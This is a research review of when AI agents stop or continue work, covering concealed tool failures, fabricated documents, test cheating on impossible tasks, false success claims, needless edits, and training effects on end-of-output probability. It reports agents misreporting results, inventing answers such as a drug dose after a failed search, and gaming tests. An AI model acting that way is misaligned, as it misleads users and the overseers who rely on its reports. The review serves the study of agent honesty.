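In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied what agents report when ordinary tools break. They gave 11 models 200 tasks that involved reading or downloading a document, and made each impossible to complete as instructed. They call a report deceptive if it implies more success than the agent achieved, so their definition doesn't require intent.

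When the file-reading tool was broken, agents failed to mention this in 62.5% of runs on average. When the file opened but didn't contain the answer, they failed to report the problem in 76.4%. In another set of tasks, the user asked the agent to download a document that didn't exist and then work with it. Agents concealed the failed download in 60.7% of these runs, and in 45.0% they wrote a fake document without indicating that it was fake.

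At least some of these agents had clear evidence that they lacked the answer. In one run, the agent wrote a program to search a file for a drug's dose, and the program printed "Dose found: None". The agent still reported a specific dose. It can't plausibly have believed it had found the dose in the file. It may have thought the user would prefer a likely answer to none, but this wouldn't excuse hiding where the answer came from.

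GPT-5's results are hard to reconcile with a general tendency to conceal failure. It always disclosed the problem when the document didn't exist, but failed to in 72.5% of runs when the document existed and the download tool was missing. Guo and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's training against deception explains GPT-5's better results on the download tasks. That training could explain how rarely GPT-5 passed off a fake document as real, but not how often it failed to mention the missing tool. GPT-5 also judged all the reports in this study, including its own.

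Three models reported failure much more often when their answers did not have to follow a fixed format. Many of the instructions for reading a file asked for one of several fixed options or for data in a set format, which may have left no obvious place to report a problem. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement, the share of runs that did not report the failure fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95.0% to 72.5% for Kimi K2, and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. So part of what looks like a preference for claiming success may come from having no accepted way to report failure.

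### Permission to stop

The main ImpossibleBench experiments had a similar limitation. The instructions told agents to stop when they found a faulty test, but the harness returned the test failures after each unsuccessful submission and required a fixed number of turns. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the run immediately by submitting a phrase that asked for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting repair tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. The effect on Opus 4.1 was much weaker.

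Leaving early also gives an agent fewer chances to cheat. This probably explains only a small part of the drop, because allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average cheating rate across all models only from 33% to 38%. GPT-5 and o3 usually seem to have preferred asking for help over cheating when they had that option. The researchers report that the option reduced performance on the original, solvable tasks relatively little.

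Permission to stop also matters when there is nothing left to fix. Mehta gave four models reports of bugs that had been fixed, with 50 runs per model. The models edited the already correct code in 60% to 90% of runs. GPT-5 did not edit code unconditionally, since it submitted an empty patch in 40% of these runs, whereas it had submitted a patch in every run on real bugs.

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, ran a larger test with 200 such tasks. They also tested 150 tasks in which an earlier patch appeared to fix the bug but was wrong or incomplete. The table shows how often two models left the code unchanged, not counting edits to tests, comments and documentation. Leaving it unchanged was correct only when the bug had already been fixed.

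| Instruction | Sonnet 4.6, bug fixed | Sonnet 4.6, faulty fix | GPT-5.4 mini, bug fixed | GPT-5.4 mini, faulty fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 70.7% | 60.5% | 77.3% |
| Edit the code to fix the bug | 56.5% | – | 36.5% | – |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | – | 47.5% | – |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or abstain if there is nothing to fix | 80.5% | 81.3% | 88.5% | 93.6% |

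Permission to abstain made both models leave code alone more often, whether it was correct or faulty. Even with permission, neither model was more likely to leave the code unchanged when the bug was fixed than when it wasn't. The two sets contain different tasks, so small differences between the columns mean little. But the pattern suggests that permission made the models more likely to abstain without making them much better at judging when they should.

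The harm was limited to code with a faulty fix. On the original bugs, with no earlier fix, permission to abstain did not lower either model's success rate. The faulty fixes may have misled the agents into thinking the work was done. If so, leaving the code alone was closer to a false success than to giving up. The measure can't distinguish the two because it records only whether the code changed, not what the agent reported.

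A general instruction to hold back has the same weakness in other settings. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) tested rules that told a coding agent to stand firm against criticism. With one model, the agent left the code unchanged after 54% to 70% of valid bug reports on unfinished work. With a method that tracked each requirement separately, it attempted a fix after all 11 valid reports and still made fewer unnecessary edits after mistaken complaints. The sample is small, but the result suggests that agents can make fewer errors of both kinds if they track what they have verified.

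*CURA* (2026) uses another safeguard in a harness for computer-use agents. Its instructions let the planning model flag a task that may be infeasible, but still require a plan. A second part of the system attempts the task and confirms that it is infeasible only if the attempt can't succeed. This takes some extra work, but a mistaken flag doesn't end the run.

### Whether the wording changes the objective

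The wording of an instruction can change an agent's behaviour almost completely. On the conflicting short problems in ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of runs when the loosest instruction asked for code that followed the specification and passed all the tests, which was impossible. It cheated in 1% when the strictest instruction told it to stop and explain any faulty test, and not to tailor the code to it. On the repair tasks, a looser instruction raised GPT-5's cheating rate only from 54% to 66%.

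These results rule out the objective of passing the visible tests regardless of instructions, at least for GPT-5 on the short problems. They fit an agent that tries to do what the user wants but needs to be told whether passing the tests or following the specification matters more. They also fit an agent that wants a good grade and takes the instruction as a clue to what the grader will accept. Or training may have taught the model to stop when it sees the word "STOP", without weighing outcomes.

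Gloaguen and colleagues argue that agents need to be told that abstaining counts as success. They note that asking the models to reproduce the bug did not help by itself, and that more reasoning made no significant difference for GPT-5.4 mini. But the instruction to reproduce the bug also told the agent to fix it afterwards, so it pushed the agent to act as well as to gather evidence. A cleaner test would ask the agent to reproduce the bug and report what it found, without mentioning a fix. The researchers also found that agents often edited the code even after establishing that the bug was gone. Those agents may still have believed that the user expected a patch.

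Wording can also push agents the other way. In *DecepEval* (2026), agents made more deceptive reports when instructions pressed them to report success than when instructions were neutral, in all three kinds of task. One agent reported that it had finished revoking a set of credentials, although the procedure required an independent check that nobody had made. An agent that otherwise cared about honesty could behave this way if it read such an instruction as permission to lie.

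When an agent has clear permission to report a problem but still conceals it, the failure is harder to explain as a misreading of what the user allows. Guo and colleagues told three models not to guess and to report any problem promptly. Concealment fell by 33 to 48 percentage points, but remained at 25% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, 30% for GLM-4.5 and 50% for Kimi K2. Some of these agents may have missed the error or followed the instruction poorly. If an agent noticed the error and understood the instruction, the likelier explanations are a trained habit of giving an answer or an objective that favours appearing to have succeeded.

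## Carrying on after the task is done

An agent runs on when it keeps acting after the environment meets the task's conditions. This is the opposite of a premature stop. It wastes time and money, and it sometimes spoils correct work.

Extra steps count as carrying on only if the agent takes them after the task is complete. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a web agent that had to add a phone and a set of pots to a shopping cart and then remove the phone. After adding the phone, the agent garbled its search for the pots, and it took 13 actions for a task that needs nine. This was inefficient, but the cart was still wrong during the extra steps, so the agent was right to keep going.

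### What running on suggests about beliefs and objectives

An agent may continue because it hasn't noticed that the task is complete. If it turns on a lamp, misreads the next camera image and keeps looking for the switch, it believes it has not yet succeeded. With that belief, continuing makes sense under almost any objective, so the behavior is evidence of what the agent believes but very weak evidence of what it is trying to achieve.

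An agent that carries on after the task is done may also be checking its work, because it can't see the hidden tests. Checking can serve both agent A, whose objective is correct code, and agent B, whose objective is the grader's acceptance, so it doesn't distinguish them. It does make it less likely that the agent's objective includes a large penalty for further work.

Repeating a finished step is harder to justify. An agent that saves the same address twice learns nothing from the second save and changes nothing. If it knows the first save worked, the second has no value for A, B or C. The agent has probably overlooked its own record or is following a habit.

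Finally, an agent may go beyond the request, for instance by adding an extra feature. It may believe that the user would want the feature, or its objective may favour something that the request doesn't mention, such as looking thorough. Asking the agent to do only what was requested would help to distinguish these explanations, because the instruction corrects the belief without changing the objective.

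### Why an agent might always check once more

An agent that values only its chance of success always has some reason to check again, because that chance never reaches 1. The earlier example, with a 0.30 chance of a fault and an independent check that exposes 80% of faults, illustrates this if the agent can keep running new checks of this kind and repair any fault it finds.

| Clean checks so far | Chance that a fault remains | Expected gain from one more check |
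|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.079 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 0.017 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 0.0034 | 0.0027 |
| 4 | 0.0007 | 0.0005 |

The expected gain from another check is 0.80 times the chance that a fault remains. This gain shrinks quickly but is always positive, so an agent that considered nothing else would keep checking until the harness stopped it.

An agent will eventually stop checking its work if its objective penalizes each check or requires only a certain chance of success. If the penalty for each check is equivalent to losing a 0.01 chance of success, the agent stops after three clean checks, because a fourth would gain only 0.0027. A satisficer that accepts a 0.95 chance of success stops after two, when the chance has reached 0.98. Even an agent with no penalty for checking should stop if checking can do harm. If each further check has a 1% chance of leading the agent to break correct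 code without noticing, then after three clean checks another would make success less likely, because this risk is greater than the expected gain.

The argument also holds only if the checks could reveal something new. Rerunning the same test on unchanged code normally gives the same result, so an agent that wants certainty gains nothing from the rerun unless it doubts the first result. Many such reruns are therefore poor evidence that an agent is seeking certainty.

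### Household tasks with a required final report

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, built the VIGIL benchmark to separate completing a task from recognizing that it is complete. In each of its 1,000 episodes, an agent in a simulated house gets an instruction such as "open the refrigerator." At every step the agent receives one first-person picture and can move, look up or down, act on an object by choosing a point in the picture, or send its final report. Its only memory is the text of up to 20 earlier turns, and it gets no feedback on whether an action worked.

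The agent can end an episode itself only by submitting a final report. The report must include a status, such as "success" or "fail", or "open" or "closed" if the task was to identify an object's state. An episode also ends if the agent makes too many invalid actions or reaches its step limit, which is between 5 and 40 depending on the task.

A program gives each episode two scores. The world-state score records whether the task's condition holds at the end. The benchmark-success score also requires a correct final report. An honest report of failure therefore does not count as benchmark success, and neither does a false claim of success or a missing report.

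The researchers tested 20 models and studied ten in more detail. The table shows six of these ten. Its last two columns come from a later experiment, described below, in which the agents received some feedback on their actions.

| Model | World-state score | Benchmark success | No report after reaching the goal | False claims of success | World-state change with feedback | Benchmark change with feedback |
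|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 4 of 577 | 225 | +13.9 points | +13.0 points |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 17 of 404 | 353 | +12.1 points | +12.6 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 4 of 292 | 302 | +4.5 points | +2.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 15 of 252 | 650 | +2.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.2% | 18.9% | 166 of 392 | 153 | +2.6 points | +3.0 points |
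| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | 201 of 399 | 49 | −0.6 points | +1.5 points |

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal almost equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of episodes, but their benchmark success rates were 37.1% and 17.4%. Most of the difference came from episodes that continued after the goal was reached because the model didn't report that it was done. InternVL sent no report in about half of the episodes in which it reached the goal, while Doubao failed to report in only 4%.

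However, a gap between the two scores doesn't always mean that the agent kept going after reaching the goal. In 41 of the 45 episodes where GPT-5.4 reached the goal without benchmark success, it had sent a report with the wrong status. RoboBrain2.5-4B scored zero on every task that required reporting an object's state, because it answered "success" or "fail" instead of naming the state.

After reaching the goal, InternVL mostly kept moving around the house. Qwen3-VL-32B behaved similarly, whereas Gemini's most common next action was to send the report. When models reported correctly, they did so an average of 0.9 to 1.9 steps after first reaching the goal. If agents reported only after gathering enough evidence that the task was done, we might expect longer and more varied delays. But some tasks allowed only five steps, which left little room for long delays.

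InternVL had this problem even in the simplest tasks, where the agent had five steps to click on an object already in view and then report. It clicked correctly in 79.2% of these episodes, but the benchmark counted only 16.0% as successes. The click changed nothing in the room, so the agent may have lacked evidence that it had worked. But under the same conditions, Doubao clicked correctly in 76.8% of episodes and succeeded in 75.2%.

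Excessive caution doesn't seem to explain InternVL's missing reports either. The prompt warned agents not to claim success just because the scene looked right. When the researchers removed these warnings, the share of all InternVL episodes that ended without a report rose only from 66.1% to 68.2%. The published prompt doesn't include the step limit, so agents may not have been told how many steps they had left to report. Chen, Fang and colleagues also caution that requiring a report may cause failures that wouldn't occur if agents only had to stop.

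Whether a model reports that it has finished can also depend on its version. The standard version of Qwen3-VL-32B sent no report in 42% of the episodes where it reached the goal. A version that reasons before answering sent no report in only 7% of such episodes, although it reached the goal less often. The researchers don't claim to know which difference in reasoning caused this.

VIGIL may also miss the most damaging cases of carrying on after the task is done, because it generally scores the final state of the world. If an agent reached its target and then wandered off, VIGIL would probably count the task as never completed.

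### False reports and the feedback experiment

The ten models that the researchers studied closely also claimed success too early. Depending on the model, 65% to 88% of these false claims came when the agent had moved no closer to its target and had changed nothing relevant to the task. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, made by far the most false claims, and 88% of them came with no progress.

Chen, Fang and colleagues warn that two explanations fit these reports equally well. The model may misjudge the state of the task, or it may use the report as a default way to exit, regardless of the evidence. As with impossible tasks, a wish to end the episode quickly can't explain why an agent chose "success" over "fail". But a trained habit could explain both the exit and the choice of "success".

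In the feedback experiment, the researchers ran the same ten models with two extra signals after each action. One showed whether the agent had been too far away to reach an object, and the other showed whether something had blocked its path. Neither showed whether the task was complete. The researchers wanted to know whether agents failed to end episodes properly only because they kept getting stuck.

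For Gemini and Doubao, both scores rose by 12 to 14 percentage points, so these models usually reported correctly when they reached additional goals. InternVL benefited much less. Obstacles blocked its path 7.4 times per episode instead of 11.9, but it still ended about as many episodes without a report, so obstacles are less likely to be the main cause of its missing reports. The agent may still have failed to recognize completion, since the signals gave at most indirect evidence of it.

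With the signals, the share of episodes in which Claude Sonnet 4 made false reports fell by 23 percentage points, and its average number of steps rose from 6.8 to 10.8. The signals should have made little difference if it had been exiting purely out of habit after a few steps. Its false reports therefore probably depended at least partly on what it believed, although a sign of trouble could also have interrupted a habit of exiting. Its benchmark success rate rose by only 0.9 points, and the share of episodes it ended without any report rose by 8.5 points. Making an agent less ready to claim success can therefore make it run longer without producing many more correct reports.

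### Coding steps after the first correct patch

In coding tasks, researchers can find when the task was completed by testing the code as it stood after each step. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) did this for five models on three collections of SWE-bench tasks. They saved each patch during the run and tested it afterwards, so the agent never saw the results.

| Model and task collection | First edit already correct | Median share of steps after first correct patch | Broke the patch, then repaired it | Broke the patch and ended with a wrong one |
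|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified | 82% | 35% | 3% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | 66% | 37% | 10% | 8% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 70% | 60% | 11% | 5% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 48% | 54% | 31% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Verified | 80% | 36% | 8% | 4% |

The column on steps covers runs that ended with a correct patch, and the others cover all runs that reached one at any point. The percentages don't show the amount of work, which varied widely. On Verified, Laguna-XS.2 took a median of 57 further steps after its first correct patch, compared with 16 for Qwen3-Coder and 6 for GPT-6 Luna. Claude Haiku 5.5 took only 10, but these were 54% of its steps because it reached a correct patch quickly.

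Agents spent 48% to 63% of these later steps on verification, such as running tests, and another 15% to 29% on exploring the repository. Stopping at the first correct patch would have avoided all of these steps, but the agents had no way to identify it.

The figures for first edits leave out runs that never reached a correct patch, so they can make the checking look less useful than it was. If Qwen3-Coder had always stopped after its first edit, it would have solved about 36% of the Verified tasks instead of 43.8%. Laguna-XS.2 would have solved about 25% of the Multilingual tasks instead of 48%. By comparison, breaking correct patches lowered Qwen3-Coder's solve rate on Verified by less than half a percentage point and Laguna-XS.2's on Multilingual by about four points.

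Much of this extra work therefore looks like useful checking, but the records don't show how much of the checking was worthwhile. Cim and colleagues classified steps by the tools and arguments the agent used, so a fifth run of the same test may still count as verification.

Only 1% to 4% of the solved runs in each setting reached a step or context limit, so the agents nearly always ended the checking themselves. This is evidence against the idea that they maximize certainty no matter how many steps it takes. It fits an agent that stops because further steps are penalized or because it has reached a threshold of certainty, but also a habit of finishing after a usual round of tests.

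Breaking correct code seems to be an uncommon cause of failure. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examined 12 tasks that no agent had solved, although each needed only a simple patch. In one, the agent abandoned a correct fix partway through. In ten others, it changed the wrong part of the code or misjudged how far the fix should extend. Hidden tests are also sometimes wrong, so Cim and colleagues may have counted some valid patches as broken.

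This evidence is more limited than the evidence on early stops. Cim and colleagues ran each task only once and did not test flagship models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, although Multi-step SWE included both. The earlier measurement covered only Qwen3.6-27B in one harness.

### Repeated actions and missed endings in other tasks

Studies of computer-use agents often group continuing after the task is done with other errors. *Are We There Yet?* (2026) tested agents that operate desktop applications for blind users. Of 2,148 attempts that completed part of the task, 410 (19.1%) involved a termination failure, but this category includes stopping too early as well as continuing without effect or repeating an action. In one case, an agent created a new sheet in Excel, then kept creating more instead of signaling that it was done.

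A similar mistake can undo the task. *Atomic-to-Compositional Generalization for Mobile Agents with A New Benchmark and Scheduling System* (2025) describes a phone agent, OS-Atlas, that was asked to turn Bluetooth on but could keep pressing the switch, turning Bluetooth off and on again. An agent that wanted Bluetooth on and knew it was on would have no reason to press again. The paper attributes the repeated presses to poor monitoring of progress, which would mean the agent didn't know Bluetooth was already on.

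Agents sometimes repeat a step even when they have a record that it was completed, though this seems rare. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) studied agents that took over partly finished work. In one task, a previous agent had already updated an address and only the final report remained. Qwen repeated the update and stopped without submitting a report, but it submitted one when it received recent transcripts of the earlier work. In the 19 tasks where the record clearly showed the completed update, the researchers found only two such repetitions, both on this task and by different models.

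Classifications of agent failures don't reliably show how often agents continue after finishing a task, either. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) uses MAST, a classification of failures in multi-agent systems that UC Berkeley researchers published in 2025. MAST has separate categories for repeating steps, not recognizing when the task is complete, and stopping too early. Repetition appeared in 71% of successful runs with Gemini 3 Flash and 59% of failed ones, so it isn't always a fault. Bi and colleagues inserted the failures in their own dataset, so it can't show how often agents naturally continue after finishing.

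There is even less evidence on agents that extend their work beyond the request. The GPT-6 Astra run that upgraded a Java library unprompted did unrequested work, but it wasn't necessarily continuing after the task was done, since the task may still have been unfinished. Hidden tests mostly check whether required behaviour is present, so they can miss an unnecessary feature that does no harm. The figures from Cim and colleagues suggest a limit on how often agents extend correct patches. In most settings, further edits to the source code made up only 2% to 6% of steps after the first correct patch, and some of those edits were probably attempts to improve the fix. The exception was Seed-OSS-36B, at 19%, on a harder set of tasks, few of which it solved.

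## How training changes the chance that a model ends its output

Training may also cause an agent to stop too early or too late by changing the probability that it ends its output. At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including the end-of-sequence token (end token for short).

Suppose the end token has the same probability, *h*, at each step. The average length of the output is then 1/*h*. If *h* is 0.01, outputs average 100 tokens, and if it is 0.02, they average 50. The share of long outputs falls even more. About 13% of outputs run past 200 tokens at 0.01, compared with under 2% at 0.02. Models compute these probabilities from a score for each token, called a logit, and adding about 0.7 to the end token's logit is enough to raise *h* from 0.01 to 0.02.

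The probability that a real model ends its output is close to zero in the middle of a sentence and may be high after a conclusion. But training can shift this probability at many positions at once, for reasons unrelated to what further text would achieve.

*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) examines four versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that describes images. Other researchers had trained these versions to mention fewer objects that aren't in the picture. The trained versions invented fewer objects, but they also named fewer of the real ones. Lee raised the end token's score directly in the original model until it named the same share of real objects as each trained version. For three of the four, this reproduced 58% to 86% of the fall in the rate of invented objects. The fourth had improved too little for a useful estimate.

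Stopping sooner does not explain most of the improvement from training. The trained versions wrote 75 to 93 words per caption, compared with 90 for the original. When Lee matched the captions by number of words, ending earlier reproduced at most 24% of the improvement. Two models can therefore make similar errors at similar rates even though only one ends early.

Lee also lowered the end token's score in the three trained versions to make them write more. They recovered only 2% to 9% of the real objects they had lost on the main test set, and 94% to 96% of the added mentions repeated a kind of object that the caption had already named. A model that ends too soon may not add anything useful when it is made to continue.

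### Reward models that favour longer answers

Developers often train models on human comparisons. People choose the better of two answers, a separate *reward model* learns to predict their choices by scoring answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce answers that score highly. If people choose the longer answer somewhat more often, the reward model can learn to score answers higher for being longer.

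In the constant-probability model, where each token ends the output with probability *h*, an output of *T* tokens contains one decision to end and *T* − 1 decisions to continue. Making the whole output more likely therefore changes the end token's score in proportion to 1 − *hT*. If *h* is 0.01, rewarding a 50-token output raises the score by 0.5 units, while rewarding a 400-token output lowers it by 3. Training with a reward model that gives longer answers higher rewards thus lowers the ending probability, even if the extra text is worthless.

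Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the benefit of such training came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three collections of comparisons. In separate runs, they also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored outputs only on how close they came to a target length. They then used language models to judge the outputs against those of the starting model.

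| Comparisons | Average tokens before and after training | Share of reward gain left at equal length | Win rate, reward model | Win rate, length formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (conversations) | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The length formula did about as well as the reward models. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have favoured long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation, because rewarding length also improved something else about the outputs. On WebGPT, the researchers also picked the longest of eight outputs from the starting model. Those outputs averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while training on the length formula produced outputs that averaged only 118 tokens and won 56%.

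The bias is hard to remove from the reward model because length and quality are partly related. On WebGPT, the correlation between score and length was 0.72. Balancing the comparisons by length brought the correlation to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Another change to the reward model's training halved the correlation without reducing accuracy. On RLCD, balancing hardly helped.

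Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, tried to isolate length bias in a second, smaller reward model. They added noise to its input to disrupt the meaning, so that it would rely on simple features such as length. During training they combined its scores with those of the main reward model, which made the main model less likely to learn the same shortcut, and afterwards they discarded the small model. The main model's scores varied less with length, and the researchers report that language models trained on those scores improved.

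### Adding up tokens in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from human comparisons without a separate reward model. For each token of an answer, it divides the token's probability under the model being trained by its probability under a frozen earlier copy, then takes the logarithm. The sum of these logarithms, multiplied by a scale β, serves as the answer's reward. DPO trains the model so that the answer people chose has a higher reward than the one they rejected.

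Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that this sum depends on length. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that every token's log-ratio has risen by 0.02. The sum is then 0.2 for an answer of 100 tokens and 0.8 for one of 400. Averaging over tokens instead gives both answers 0.002. Lu and colleagues prefer to draw the same number of tokens at random from each answer, because averaging smooths away the differences between tokens. Drawing 100 tokens from each gives both answers 0.2. SimPO, another variant described in Raheja and Pochhi's (2026) survey of these methods, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, averages over tokens and doesn't use the frozen copy.

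The arithmetic leaves open whether DPO makes answers longer, because length has two opposing effects. If the chosen answer has 400 tokens and the rejected one 100, DPO already scores the chosen answer 0.6 ahead, and it gives less weight to pairs in which the chosen answer leads. This pair's weight is about 0.35, and it would be 0.65 if people had chosen the short answer. But the same small gain per token adds up to four times as much in the longer answer, so making a long chosen answer more likely is an easy way to reduce the loss. This second effect may be larger in practice. Lu and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which models trained with DPO wrote answers almost twice as long as those in the training data, although a preference for longer answers in the data probably contributed.

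Other sums over tokens can favour short outputs. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so a longer text usually has a lower total log-probability. At an average of −0.5 per token, 100 tokens score −50 and 400 score −200. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows in a toy proof that a model trained to maximise this total would end its output at any point where the end token is the most likely next token. The paper gives this as a reason to subtract a second model's log-probabilities, so that a token can either raise or lower the total.

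*Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) describes the opposite problem. Almost every token received a reward of zero or more, regardless of what it contributed, and the end token received no distinctive reward. The model wrote longer and longer outputs until the researchers moved the whole reward for an output to its end token. In both cases, the loss unintentionally penalized or rewarded continuing.

### Dividing by the length of the answer

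Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers often uses *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program scores them. GRPO computes each answer's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The advantage is positive for answers above the average and negative for answers below it. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, and GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the loss by the number of tokens in the answer.

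Because the penalty is divided by the number of tokens in the answer, a penalty of 1 comes to 0.01 per token in a wrong answer of 100 tokens, but only 0.001 per token in one of 1,000. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this makes a model favour shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones.

The next table uses the constant-probability model to show the push on the end token from a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 when *h* is 0.01. A positive push makes ending more likely.

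| Length of the wrong answer | Push if the loss adds up tokens | Push if it divides by length |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | −0.5 | −0.010 |
| 100 tokens | 0 | 0 |
| 400 tokens | +3 | +0.0075 |
| 1,000 tokens | +9 | +0.009 |

If the loss is summed over tokens, the 1,000-token failure pushes the model towards ending its output 18 times as hard as the 50-token failure pushes against it. If each output's loss is divided by its length, the two effects almost cancel, so training does little to shorten the model's longest failures.

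Liu and colleagues' corrected method, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead of the answer's length and drops the division by the standard deviation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with each method. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward began to level off. Under Dr. GRPO, answers grew less, and wrong answers on the test problems were much shorter. Other researchers had often taken growing length as a sign that a model was learning to reflect on its work. Liu and colleagues changed two terms at once, so their comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from changing the division by length.

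They found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, an older method whose formula doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from the first stage of training, where it is harmless because all texts have the same length. If so, the division affected when these models stopped writing, though nobody included it for that purpose.

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect is not large in GRPO, because the pushes from right and wrong answers roughly balance, and that the bias matters more in GSPO, a variant that leaves far more tokens out of each update. In the constant-probability model, the pushes balance on average if right and wrong answers are equally long, because the advantages in a group add to zero. However, *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers tended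 to be longer than right ones in a small Qwen model trained with GRPO. The loss may have caused that gap, or harder questions may have led to longer attempts.

How often a model fails in training should also affect how long its outputs are. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training with a related method on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than training on right answers alone. A model that failed many of its training tasks could therefore learn to write more, whether or not the extra text helped it succeed.

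### Pressures on the end token itself

In training, software cuts off any output that reaches a length limit, and a developer may penalise the output for lacking an end token. Suppose the limit is 1,000 tokens and *h*, the chance that the model ends its output at each token, is 0.001. About 37% of outputs then reach the limit, so a penalty of 1 lowers the average reward by 0.37. If *h* doubles to 0.002, the penalty lowers the average reward by only 0.14. Ending sooner therefore raises the average reward by 0.23, even if none of the model's answers improve.

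Even without an explicit penalty, a grader can create the same pressure by marking a cut-off answer wrong for lacking a conclusion. Learning to finish in time is sensible if the same limit applies when the model is used. But a model that has no way to detect the limit may learn to end all its outputs sooner. Greenblatt guesses that this kind of pressure contributes to agents stopping as their context window fills.

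Developers can also act before an output reaches the limit, either by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows with length or by leaving very long outputs out of training, which neither rewards nor punishes their length. Singhal and colleagues tried both methods on their three collections of comparisons. The penalty worked only on RLCD, where it shortened outputs from 94 tokens to 72, and leaving out long outputs worked only on WebGPT, where it shortened them from 230 to 127. Each method failed on the other two collections because the reward did not rise during training. Even where the methods worked, the judges slightly preferred the outputs of ordinary training.

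Mistakes in handling *padding* can change the ending probability. Training software processes several texts at once and pads the shorter ones with filler tokens, which the loss should ignore. Some developers use the end token as the filler. If the loss then ignores every end token, it also ignores the real one that closes each text, and the model gets no training in when to stop. If the loss ignores none of them, the model trains on long rows of end tokens.

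In *Not All Tokens Matter Equally* (2026), researchers deliberately left the end token out of training for some models that wrote chest X-ray reports. Those models gave the end token little probability near the point where the reference report ended. Including the token in training produced a clear peak in its probability there. Giving it extra weight brought the average length close to that of the reference reports on one dataset, but it could also make reports too short, especially on another.

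Training can also target the end token to produce longer text. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) proposes making image captions more detailed by gradually lowering only the end token's probability, but leaves open what a model would add. The extra text in Lee's captions was mostly repetition. But Lee changed a score in an already trained model, and a model that adapts during training might add more useful text.

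### What corrections for length achieve

Most of these corrections change length, but it is harder to tell whether they remove the model's reliance on a shortcut or move it to another one.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO on a reward model's scores, minus a penalty for every 100 tokens. They used penalties of 0, 4 and 8 points, with four runs for each. As the penalty rose to 8, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170. The model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while the share of open-ended trivia questions it answered correctly fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the changes.

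Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure to score well had shifted from making answers longer to making them more confident. Expressions of doubt take up tokens, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models tend to favour confident text. Another possible explanation for the loss of accuracy is that shorter answers leave less room to work things out. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so it had probably not lost knowledge, but those questions also need less writing. The experiment gives clearer evidence of the side effect than of its cause.

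A correction can also appear to succeed while creating new biases. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method for adjusting reward scores according to length by applying it to five reward models. Across a standard set of prompts, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five models now tended to score shorter answers higher, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one. On mathematics problems, all five still tended to score longer answers higher. Training on such scores could make a model end its output sooner on some tasks and later on others, even though the overall correlation is close to zero.

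They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can establish that a correction has worked, because the trained model will write different answers. An evaluator has to examine the trained model's own outputs, including features that the correction did not target. They surveyed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough information to do this.

Their proof concerns corrections to a reward. Dr. GRPO changes how the loss uses the reward, not the reward itself, so it adds no new penalty that could push the model towards confidence. Liu and colleagues compared the methods mainly on reward, accuracy and length, which leaves the effect on expressed confidence unknown.

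### From longer messages to longer runs

All these results concern single outputs, but an agent's run consists of many. An agent that sends 40 messages of 100 tokens writes as much as one that sends 10 messages of 400. If the harness ends the run at the first message without a tool call, and each message has a 2% chance of lacking one, the run lasts 50 messages on average, regardless of their length.

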